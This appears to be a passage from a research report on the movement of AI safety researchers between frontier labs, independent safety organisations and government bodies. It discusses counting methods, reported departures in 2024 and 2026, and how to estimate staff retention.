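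Zeki found that, of the people who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent joined Anthropic, 21 per cent joined Meta and 14 per cent joined OpenAI. The other 40 per cent went elsewhere. Nolan mentions several who founded startups, and this group would also include anyone who moved to a university, a government body or an independent safety organisation. A breakdown of the 40 per cent, with safety researchers listed separately, would be far more useful for studying movement between sectors than the rates at which labs hire from one another.

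### Following authors from one paper to the next

Academic papers offer another way to trace careers, because authors normally state where they work. An analyst sorts each author's papers by date and treats a change of affiliation as a change of job. Someone who lists Berkeley on a paper in March 2024 and Anthropic on one in June 2025 apparently moved in between.

Researchers developed this approach to study careers in science generally. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. About 10 per cent of the publications in the study had an author with several affiliations, and in those cases the study used the one listed first. That rule is simple to apply, but a professor who takes a part-time job at a lab and keeps listing the university first will never appear to move. If the professor changes the order from one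 paper to the next, they will appear to move back and forth.

Part-time jobs of this kind have been common in AI. A 2021 study of AI researchers' moves from universities to industry named Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other leading scientists who had taken full- or part-time positions at technology companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) used OpenAlex data and found that many leading researchers had moved to industry over the previous decade, especially to big technology firms.

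Young, highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave academia for industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Because the two groups were chosen to be very different, the comparison reveals little about a typical researcher. But it suggests that counting departures understates what universities lose. The same could be true of a nonprofit whose most cited researchers leave for a lab.

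The method's main weakness is that it loses track of people who stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by linking publications to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers, which show where people worked even when they published nothing. The share of AI researchers in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. After moving permanently from academia to industry, researchers wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average, according to the university's summary of the paper. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper.

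In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found a similar shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. They estimate that about 1,000 fewer AI papers are published each year because researchers publish less after moving to these firms.

A fall of this size delays the evidence that a researcher has changed employers. Someone who used to publish two papers a year and now publishes 0.7 will take about 17 months on average to produce the first paper with the new affiliation, compared with six months at the old pace. Some researchers will never publish again. Company policy can add to the delay. Nolan notes that DeepMind tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some research into generative AI.

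Researchers who join labs may publish less than those who join independent organisations, so author affiliations could give the wrong direction of net movement between the two. Suppose 20 safety researchers move in each direction in a year. If half of those who join labs publish within two years, and nine in ten of those who join independent organisations do, an analyst would count 10 moves to labs and 18 to independent organisations. The analyst would report a net flow towards independent organisations when the real net flow was zero. Safety teams may publish more than other industry researchers, which would reduce the bias, but an analyst would have to measure their publication rates before trusting the result.

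Several recent studies have assembled papers on AI safety for purposes other than tracking careers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the output of universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It splits the credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, and counts 438 papers on safety and reliability from universities and 255 from companies. Companies therefore produced about 37 per cent of this research, compared with 29 per cent of all the generative AI research in the dataset. This is useful for comparing output by sector, but it doesn't show whether the companies' authors had come from universities or how long they stayed.

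*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. Co-authorship between researchers at a lab and a nonprofit may make a later move easier, but it doesn't mean that either has changed jobs.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) comes closer to what a career study would need. It extends an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 named organisations and a list of individual researchers. The organisations include Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so an analyst could use the collection to follow people between labs, independent organisations and government. However, the analyst would lose track of anyone who left for an unlisted employer,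 unless that person was also one of the named researchers, and so would need to search for each author's later papers regardless of affiliation.

Author affiliations on papers are a poor guide to career moves in much of the field. Detecting a move requires at least two papers, which excludes many people early in their careers. Policy staff and engineers often publish little under their own names, and safety organisations release some of their work as blog posts or reports that may never reach a publication database. These data also can't distinguish someone who leaves safety research for unpublished capabilities work at a lab from someone who has retired.

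## Counts of publicly reported departures from frontier labs

A news report or resignation letter can put a date on a departure months before the person's LinkedIn profile or next paper does, and it often gives a reason. It can also identify someone as a safety researcher, which commercial data on lab staff can't do. However, journalists cover only a few of the people who leave, and those few are not typical.

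Jacob Coxon, whose resignation was the most widely read of 2026, did not work in safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His post announcing the decision soon had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Whether a count of departures includes him depends on whether it covers everyone who resigned over AI safety or only safety researchers.

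### Why some departures make the news

Although senior people get more coverage, seniority doesn't explain the response to Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for four months. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. He thought the reach and the political moment had changed more than the argument. Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and two team leaders who stayed at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed some of what he said.

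One well-publicised departure can also lead to reports of others. Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August, before Coxon's post, and published his essay two weeks later, on 11 September. He had planned to write about the decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him do it sooner. Also on 11 September, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) covered Benton's exit and that of Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind. It reported that both came days after Coxon's, which is wrong for Benton. If an analyst dated departures by their press coverage, Coxon's would appear to have started a wave.

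Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his resignation letter on Twitter on his last day, 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he writes that he just wanted to say goodbye and hadn't expected so many people to share the letter. If he had sent it only to colleagues, outsiders would probably have learned of his departure from a change to his online profile, if at all.

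Public letters can also leave out a lot. Sharma writes of pressures at Anthropic "to set aside what matters most", and a footnote names two internal documents that discuss this in more detail, which he says he would like to share but can't because of confidentiality agreements. CNN (2026) called the letter cryptic. An analyst coding reasons for leaving would have to guess whether to put Sharma under safety concerns, a change of vocation or both.

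People under similar agreements may publish nothing. Former employees who still own shares in a company also have a financial reason to keep quiet, since they lose money if criticism lowers its value. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Moves within a company are even harder to see. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became VP of Research and Safety. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) names Heidecke, Glaese and the interim replacement, Saachi Jain. A researcher who used the reorganisation to move from safety to capabilities work would probably not appear in such an article. OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team by February, according to a Platformer report cited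 by CNN. Without knowing what each member did next, nobody can tell how many safety researchers OpenAI lost.

### Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI

In an early estimate from August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety at the company were left, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI*. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as humans. On these numbers, about 14 people, or 47 per cent, had left. Kokotajlo described a slow and steady exodus over the course of 2024, so the period was at most eight months.

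The 30 people Kokotajlo counted were trying to prevent catastrophes from future systems. He excluded OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of its existing products. Goldman names ten people who left: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than humans, and Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

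Kokotajlo himself left in April 2024, and William Saunders left earlier that year, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was on a safety team at the time. The other, Pavel Izmailov, had spent time on one but was working on reasoning. Adding these four to Goldman's ten gives exactly 14, but this may be a coincidence because Goldman's article doesn't list everyone Kokotajlo had in mind. If he counted the two dismissals, 12 of the 30, or 40 per cent, resigned.

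It is also unclear how he counted people who changed teams. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left, and Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He presumably counted them among the 16, but he may not have included people who moved to unrelated work at OpenAI. If 3 of the 14 were in that position, the share who had left the company would be 37 per cent.

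Kokotajlo was well placed to make an estimate, but he didn't have staff records. All ten people on Goldman's list left after he did, so he must have relied on friends at the company, public announcements or both. He was also a public critic of OpenAI. Both his numbers are round guesses. If the group started with between 27 and 33 people and ended with between 14 and 18, the share who left was between 33 and 58 per cent. Even 33 per cent is high for eight months, since SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI as a whole lost about a third of its new hires over two years.

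An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but suspected many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He did not think they had coordinated, and described them as "sort of individually giving up".

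The estimate became broader and more certain when others repeated it. That October, Fortune (2024) wrote that it had become clear by August that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That phrase could easily include the product safety staff Kokotajlo had excluded. If OpenAI had 100 safety staff in this wider sense, the same 14 departures would have been 14 per cent of them.

For tracking movement between sectors, researchers' destinations matter more than the total number of departures. Goldman reported in Fortune that Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic and that Sutskever founded his own company, but did not say where the other seven went. OpenAI lost Leike and Schulman, but their moves didn't reduce the number of safety researchers at frontier labs. If several of the seven also went to Anthropic, as seems quite possible, OpenAI could have lost half of its AGI safety staff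 while the labs as a group lost far fewer.

### Reported departures in 2026

The table lists people who left a frontier lab between January and early October 2026 and who worked on safety or ethics, or gave the dangers of AI as their reason for leaving. Each date is the date of departure if known, and otherwise the date of the first reports.

| Person | Lab | Role | Date | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
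| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of Safeguards Research | 9 February | None stated |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | By mid-July | None stated |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI | Head of safety systems | July | None stated |
| Chloé Bakalar | OpenAI | Head of ethics | August | None stated |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | Led a safety research team | Late August | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Safety researcher | September | METR |
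| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Researcher on model training | September | None stated |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | October | None stated |
| *Dismissals:* three unnamed employees | OpenAI | Not given | 1 October | Not given |

Sharma, Turner and Benton published their own accounts. Axios interviewed Coxon, and NBC News interviewed Benton and Engels. The evidence for Heidecke and Bakalar is less direct, because Stan relies on a report in Wired and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* relies on one in the Financial Times.

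Robinson announced his departure in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear plants.

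A stricter rule would exclude three of these eight people, leaving five. Coxon was not a safety researcher. Bakalar worked on ethics, although Tom's Guide called her the latest in a string of safety leaders to leave OpenAI. Robinson wrote reports about safety, but it is debatable whether that counts as research.

A looser rule would add people like Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI and resigned in March. Michigan Public (2026) covered her resignation alongside OpenAI's defence of its agreement with the Pentagon. Turner also resigned over a military contract, Google's, but the table includes him because OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) identifies him as an AI safety researcher.

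Leaving out the dismissals, the destinations of the eight people who left in 2026 compare with those of Goldman's ten as follows:

| Destination | OpenAI, 2024 | Three labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier lab | 2 | 0 |
| Independent safety organisation | 0 | 2 |
| Government | 0 | 0 |
| New company | 1 | 0 |
| None stated | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

These are only the publicly visible cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of departing safety researchers go to each kind of employer, or to show that departures have shifted from other labs to METR. Most destinations are missing, and the known ones may have been reported because they were more newsworthy. Someone who leaves a lab to hold AI companies accountable has a good reason to announce it, while someone who joins a rival lab may prefer to say little.

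Two of the six people without a stated destination seem to have meant to leave AI work, at least for a while. Sharma hoped to study poetry and did not know what would come next, and Coxon was leaving the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Where the other four went is unknown. If all four later joined other labs, the table would show four moves to labs and two to independent organisations. Newspapers rarely check where someone is working six months after a resignation, so an analyst would have to look these people up again.

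The three dismissals should be treated separately because the employer decided that these employees would leave. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presented the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. She did not name the three or give their roles, so they may not have been safety researchers. If one of them later joined METR, the move would count towards the flow from labs to independent organisations, but it would be poor evidence that lab researchers prefer to work at such organisations.

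### How much the counting rules matter

Counts can differ widely even for star researchers, whose moves attract the most press coverage. In late August 2026, an automated research tool made by Keenable searched the web twice for researchers who had moved between frontier labs since January 2025. Keenable's *OpenAI and Meta account for half of the identified frontier-lab researcher moves* (2026) found 21 moves up to 24 August, while its *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) found 51 up to 27 August.

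The three extra days can't explain all 30 of the extra moves. The longer list has more detailed rules, which count research engineers, research leaders and technical founders as well as researchers, and treat all of Meta's AI groups as one lab. The shorter list doesn't define "researcher" and comes from five rounds of searching, so some of the difference may come from how thoroughly the tool searched rather than from the rules. Keenable did not check either list.

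The choice of list also affects the apparent pattern of movement. A third of the moves on the shorter list ended at Meta, compared with about half on the longer one. The shorter list shows three people going from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and the longer one shows four. An analyst who compared one list from 2025 with another from 2026 could easily mistake a change in method for a change in where people go.

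Both lists count only moves that end at another frontier lab, so they exclude Benton and Engels, along with anyone who left a lab for a university or a government job. The lists therefore can't measure how many people leave frontier labs altogether.

A more useful comparison would use two lists of safety researchers' departures, drawn from different kinds of sources, such as press reports and archived team pages. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. Suppose press reports reveal 10 departures, team pages reveal 40, and 8 appear in both. The team pages then reveal 80 per cent of the departures reported in the press. If they reveal the same share of all departures, there were about 50 in total.

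The estimate would be too low if the same people tended to appear on both lists. They probably would, because the head of a team is more likely than a junior engineer to be on a public team page and to make the news. But the estimate would still give a rough idea of how many departures go unreported, which a press list alone can't do.

### Two readings of the autumn departures

The autumn departures could be a sign that safety researchers had begun to turn away from the labs. Benton and Engels left for the same independent organisation because both wanted more transparency about incidents involving advanced AI. Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that he wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

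Independent organisations were also recruiting lab staff. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter urging people at frontier companies who prioritise safety to leave. Bengio (2026) invited them to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, and wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He doesn't say how many of LawZero's researchers had come from labs, and the letter appeared too late to have caused any of the departures in the table.

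The other interpretation is that a few conspicuous people left while the labs kept hiring. Many lab employees shared the leavers' worries and stayed. In July, more than 1,300 people across the frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and kept his job. Turner, who writes online as turntrout, says that over 250 Google DeepMind employees signed a petition he organised against unrestricted military use, but the table lists only his resignation over the contract.

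Concern about AI risk therefore only weakly predicts who will leave. Benton described former colleagues who felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Even Bengio accepted that lab employees have access to far more information and resources than the public does. These reasons might keep people at the labs for years or only until the next serious incident.

Competition for researchers also continued. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left it for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported. Neither was known for safety research, so their moves provide little evidence about hiring on safety teams. Carlsmith's move from an AI safety funder to Anthropic in late 2025 is more relevant, but as a single case it is no better evidence of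 a trend than Benton's.

To decide between the two readings, an analyst would need the number of safety researchers at each lab when the period began. Between late August and early October, three people in the table left safety teams: Benton, Engels and Robinson. Whether three is a lot depends on how many people they left behind:

| Estimate of lab safety staff | People | Three departures as a share | Expected in five weeks at 12% turnover a year |
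|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, three labs | 85 | 3.5% | About 1 |
| Olson, four labs | 373 | 0.8% | About 4 |

The 12 per cent is roughly what SignalFire's company-wide retention figures imply for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three departures in five weeks is about three times normal turnover on McAleese's count and slightly below normal on Olson's. Even the first result would be weak evidence of a turn away from the labs, since these five weeks stand out only because several people announced their departures in them. The second result doesn't show that turnover was normal, because the three departures don't include quiet exits.

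A departure rate would not show the net direction of movement either, because that also depends on how many safety researchers the labs hired from independent organisations in the same weeks. Comparing these figures with those for autumn 2025 would show whether anything had changed. Labs could supply most of this data from payroll records, provided they used the same definition of a safety researcher throughout and included people who had moved to other teams.

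## Staff retention at independent safety organisations

METR does not appear to publish a turnover or retention rate, and there is no widely used figure for Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR AI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SignalFire's retention rates cover labs and large technology companies, not independent safety organisations. Resignations from these organisations also rarely make the news, so anyone who wants to know how long researchers stay has to piece it together from staff lists, financial filings and personal announcements.

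Other employers routinely publish staff turnover figures. The Washington Office of Financial Management (2025) reports that 1.3 per cent of Washington State's executive branch staff moved to another state agency in fiscal year 2025, while 9.3 per cent left state service. Similar percentages for independent safety organisations would distinguish people who moved to another independent organisation from people who left the sector, but an analyst would still need to know how many of those who left went to labs.

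### What staff lists and filings record

In November 2026, METR's team page listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, with separate sections for leadership and policy. The page doesn't list start dates or former employees, so an analyst can find departures only by comparing copies saved at different times.

Some people who disappear from a staff list still work at the organisation. Hjalmar Wijk is not among METR's technical staff on the November page, but his staff profile, METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*, gives his title as chief scientist. Someone comparing only the staff lists would count his promotion as an exit. Thomas Kwa is missing because he left. His profile, METR's *Thomas Kwa*, was still online on 25 August 2026, which dates his removal from the site to within about three months. The two pages don't show that he went to OpenAI, which he announced himself.

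Team pages also go out of date. When a reader asked about the staff list after the end-of-year update from MIRI (2024), a new employee confirmed that it was missing recent hires. Copies saved a year apart will also miss anyone who joined and left in between, which makes retention look better than it was.

Tax filings are useful for tracking staff departures. Most US nonprofits of significant size must file a public return, Form 990. It lists directors, officers and the best-paid employees, so comparing returns from successive years may show that a senior researcher has left. It also gives the total number of people employed at any time in the calendar year, including those who left. If a nonprofit reports 44 employees for 2025 and its team page shows 36 on 31 December, about 8 people left during the year.

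That subtraction works only if both sources cover the same people. Interns may be on the payroll but not the team page, while contractors and staff abroad may be on the team page but not the payroll. Filings are also slow, since a nonprofit with an extension can file more than ten months after its financial year ends.

British accounts, which cover London organisations such as Apollo Research, give the average number of employees over the year. An average of 20 could mean that the same 20 people stayed all year, or that half left in June and were replaced immediately. Larger charities also report how many employees earned over £60,000, by pay band and without names. The public register of companies gives exact appointment and resignation dates, but only for directors.

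Reports to donors tend to describe arrivals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions a new chief operating officer, researchers hired from PhD programmes and contractors who became full-time employees, but no departures. The contractors also make tenure harder to measure, because counting from the start of their full-time contracts leaves out their earlier work for METR.

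Staff totals from different years don't reveal departures either. METR had about 20 people according to a recruitment page online in June 2025, and 35 by August 2026 according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. The growth is also uncertain, because McAleese had guessed 31 FTEs by September 2025. Either METR hired very fast that summer or the recruitment page was already out of date.

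### Calculating tenure when most people haven't left

Even with exact dates for everyone, the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer. Suppose an organisation has hired ten researchers. Four left after 6, 12, 18 and 30 months, and the six who still work there joined 3, 9, 15, 24, 36 and 48 months ago.

The four completed stays average 16.5 months. This underestimates how long researchers stay, because it leaves out the two people with the longest service. Averaging all ten stays so far gives 20.1 months, which is also too low because six are still continuing. Statisticians call these six stays right-censored, meaning that their length so far is known but their final length is not.

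Analysts usually estimate retention with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person for as long as the analyst can follow them. Each time someone leaves, the analyst calculates the share of people followed to that point who stayed, and multiplies it by the shares from all earlier departures.

| Time since joining | People followed to that point | People who stayed on | Estimated share still employed |
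|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| 12 months | 7 | 6 | 76% |
| 18 months | 5 | 4 | 61% |
| 30 months | 3 | 2 | 41% |

Only nine people count at six months because the tenth joined three months ago. The estimated share still employed at 12 months is 8/9 × 6/7, or 76 per cent. This share drops below half at 30 months, which is the estimated median stay. Even if everyone who reached 48 months left at that point, the estimated mean would be 30.5 months, nearly twice the average of the completed stays.

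Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Estimated two-year retention is 61 per cent, but the simplest 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 26 to 96 per cent. Data from an organisation of METR's size would give a somewhat more precise estimate, though an analyst would probably need to pool several organisations to say much about the sector.

The average length of completed stays is most misleading at young, fast-growing organisations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, so no completed stay at METR can be much longer than four years. Kwa was there for about 1.7 years. An average of stays like his would be short even if nearly all his colleagues went on to stay for a decade.

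The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that recent hires will leave at the same rate as earlier hires did at the same stage. If labs recruit from nonprofits more aggressively in 2027 than they did in 2024, the method will overestimate retention among people who have just joined.

### When the job disappears

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, so everyone still working there lost their job, whether or not they wanted to leave. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* records the year of closure but not how long the staff had stayed. Retention figures depend on how such closures are treated. If two people in a team of ten resign and the institute then closes, retention is 80% just before the closure and zero after it.

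If a funder wants to know how long its grants keep researchers in independent work, the closure should count as an exit. An analyst studying whether people choose to leave can instead treat the eight as right-censored on the closing date. That works less well if some staff resigned early, partly because they saw the closure coming.

A group can also close because its leader leaves. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024 too, and Bowman works at Anthropic. If his move caused the closure, counting only the move would understate the university's loss.

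MIRI survived but changed its focus. After two decades spent mainly on technical research, it began to scale that work back in late 2020. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change", because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part ways with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the theory of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions.

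MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or letting it run independently under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI members but received relatively little, and they would probably have to apply for grants individually. A payroll dataset would count such researchers as having left the field, although Demski was going back to his research without a salary.

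Spending figures would hardly show how MIRI's staff and work changed. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, close to the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its team was largest (MIRI, 2025). By 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff and a separate governance team, and did little technical alignment research. A single retention rate for MIRI would combine people who resigned, people whose work MIRI ended and people who stayed but stopped doing technical research.

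Reorganisations can also look like departures in staffing data. METR began as a team at ARC, and in an old job advert, METR's *Engineering Lead*, the employer is still listed as "ARC Evals (now METR)". Someone comparing ARC's staff before and after the split would see a large group leave, though its members kept the same work and colleagues. McAleese lists ARC with only 4 FTEs in 2025, so counting the split as resignations would make its retention look very poor.

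### Moves to labs and to other independents

The clearest cases of researchers leaving independent organisations for labs come from people who announced their moves. Fabien Roger left Redwood Research to join a safety team at Anthropic. Kwa left METR to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at OpenAI. Gabriel Wu worked with ARC before joining OpenAI, according to a career history that a funder published.

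People also move between independent organisations:

| Person | Earlier organisation | Later organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fabien Roger | Redwood Research | Anthropic |
| Thomas Kwa | METR | OpenAI |
| Gabriel Wu | ARC | OpenAI |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Redwood Research | METR |
| Daniel Filan | MIRI | METR |
| Lawrence Chan | Redwood Research, then ARC | METR |

The even split between labs and METR in this table only reflects which moves people wrote about. Four of the six moves involve METR because its staffing has drawn unusual public attention. Some entries are also debatable. METR's team page lists Greenblatt but doesn't show whether he kept a role at Redwood, and Chan's move from ARC may just be a result of the ARC split.

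Barnes has given the closest thing to a count. In an online discussion about whether METR takes experienced people away from other safety work, she named from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety research. Twenty-one had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked on it full-time at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so.

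Not all of the nine moved directly from an independent organisation to Anthropic. Barnes did not separate universities from nonprofits, and one of the nine, Collin Burns, had already worked at a lab; he was among the ten people Goldman reported leaving OpenAI in 2024. The list also omits anyone who left Anthropic for a nonprofit. But it suggests that Anthropic got more of its experienced safety staff from other labs than from independent organisations.

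Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI but gave no destination for seven of them. Six of those seven are on Barnes's list of Anthropic staff. Most of the ten therefore went to another lab, and independent organisations gained little from their departures.

Barnes originally said that only two or three of METR's own staff had worked full-time on technical safety before they joined. Another participant looked through the staff list and recognised about half the names as long-standing members of the AI safety community. Barnes replied that most of these people had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, or had done safety research only part-time, though she accepted that her first claim was an overstatement. An analyst would therefore find that METR hired mostly from outside the field under Barnes's definition, but hired many people from within it under the other participant's.

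### Why people leave or stay

Pay is the most obvious reason to expect staff to move to the labs, but the salary gap may be smaller than many people assume. In its recruitment material, METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top labs. In 2025 its recruitment page listed salaries of $158,000 to $420,000 for researchers and engineers. By August 2026 the top of its range had reached $503,000, according to 金融界, and Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow but couldn't find enough people.

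Base salary excludes shares, however, which nonprofits cannot offer. At a lab whose value is rising fast, shares could be worth far more than the salary. Kwa said money was not the largest factor in his decision, and that he might accept lower pay for a job that did twice as much good, but not by default. When Roger announced his move, one commenter urged him to get rid of his Anthropic shares in case they affected his thinking. If shares do have that effect, they could keep people at labs as well as attract them.

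Roger said beforehand that he would decide within months whether to stay at Anthropic or go back to Redwood. When the time came, he stayed because he was in the middle of projects that would be hard to do elsewhere. His review after a year is more informative than most accounts of a move because it compares what he expected with what he found.

He had most underestimated the value of data, such as records of how hundreds of Anthropic employees used coding agents and results from training real models. He had most overestimated how much easier it would be to run experiments that were also possible at a well-funded nonprofit. He thought private access to the best models mattered less than people claim, partly because open models were not far behind. He described his output over the year as relatively low and planned to work more closely with his former colleagues at Redwood.

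Staff at independent organisations can sometimes get access inside AI companies without changing employer. METR reported in June 2026 that it had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and that one of its researchers had worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test its monitoring. Such arrangements weaken one reason for leaving, but they need the companies' permission and may not include the kind of data Roger found most useful.

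Independence also attracts people in the other direction, as it did Benton. But it is less valuable if evaluators see their job as a route into the companies they assess, which worried one reader of Kwa's announcement. Retention at METR therefore affects the credibility of its work as well as its capacity.

Some researchers stay or leave for reasons that have little to do with either employer. In the discussion with Barnes, a participant thought Google DeepMind drew fewer safety researchers away from other organisations than it might have because many preferred to live in London. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there. 80,000 Hours later introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which works on aligning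 superintelligence.

Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and in government. In an exchange in July 2026, he argued that a senior researcher can matter more in a nonprofit or government post than as one more senior hire at a lab. A lab with many experienced safety researchers may do much the same work without another, whereas a small nonprofit may be unable to start a project or supervise junior staff until it finds a senior researcher. This fits what employers told MATS Research about the shortage of research leads. Irving has a stake in the question, since he now runs a nonprofit that needs senior researchers.

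The case for working at a lab is that only employees can change how a company trains and monitors its models, and that some research needs data the company won't release. Kwa thought OpenAI was a better place than METR to study whether recursive self-improvement was imminent, and he wanted to tell the world what he found. Several readers objected that OpenAI would use a good model of the process to speed it up. Kwa conceded that his work could easily do more harm than good if his team couldn't publish something meaningful within four to six months, and said he would probably quit or change teams if that happened.

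In the same announcement, he still advised the average research engineer who wanted to do the most good to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic, unless they had a specific reason to be at a lab.

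## Movement into and out of government AI safety bodies

Government AI safety bodies recruit from the same small group of experienced researchers as METR and the labs. Legislators sometimes ask how many people work at these bodies, so there are some official staff numbers for the UK and the EU. The answers seldom cover where recruits came from or where leavers went. Most of what is known about these moves comes from announcements about a few senior people.

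### The UK AI Security Institute

In February 2024, a minister told Parliament that the UK institute (AISI) and the government's AI Policy Directorate had roughly 200 officials between them, but he gave no separate number for AISI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AISI has since reported more than 100 technical staff on its website, about twice McAleese's September 2025 guess. That number is probably from late 2025 or early 2026, because the same page still names an interim director and a chief scientist who have both left those roles.

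The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, writes that the UK and US AI safety institutes both made recruiting people with experience at frontier AI companies a key performance indicator. A later ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as sources of the UK institute's technical staff, but doesn't give the number from each. A hiring target also doesn't count departures, so the institute could meet its target by hiring 20 people from labs in a year even if 20 others went back, leaving a net flow of zero.

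Geoffrey Irving is the best-documented recruit. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recounts leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined AISI in April 2024, after some months of travel and independent work. Someone who left one payroll in December and joined another in April would not appear in the US Census Bureau's tables of job moves, because the break between jobs is too long.

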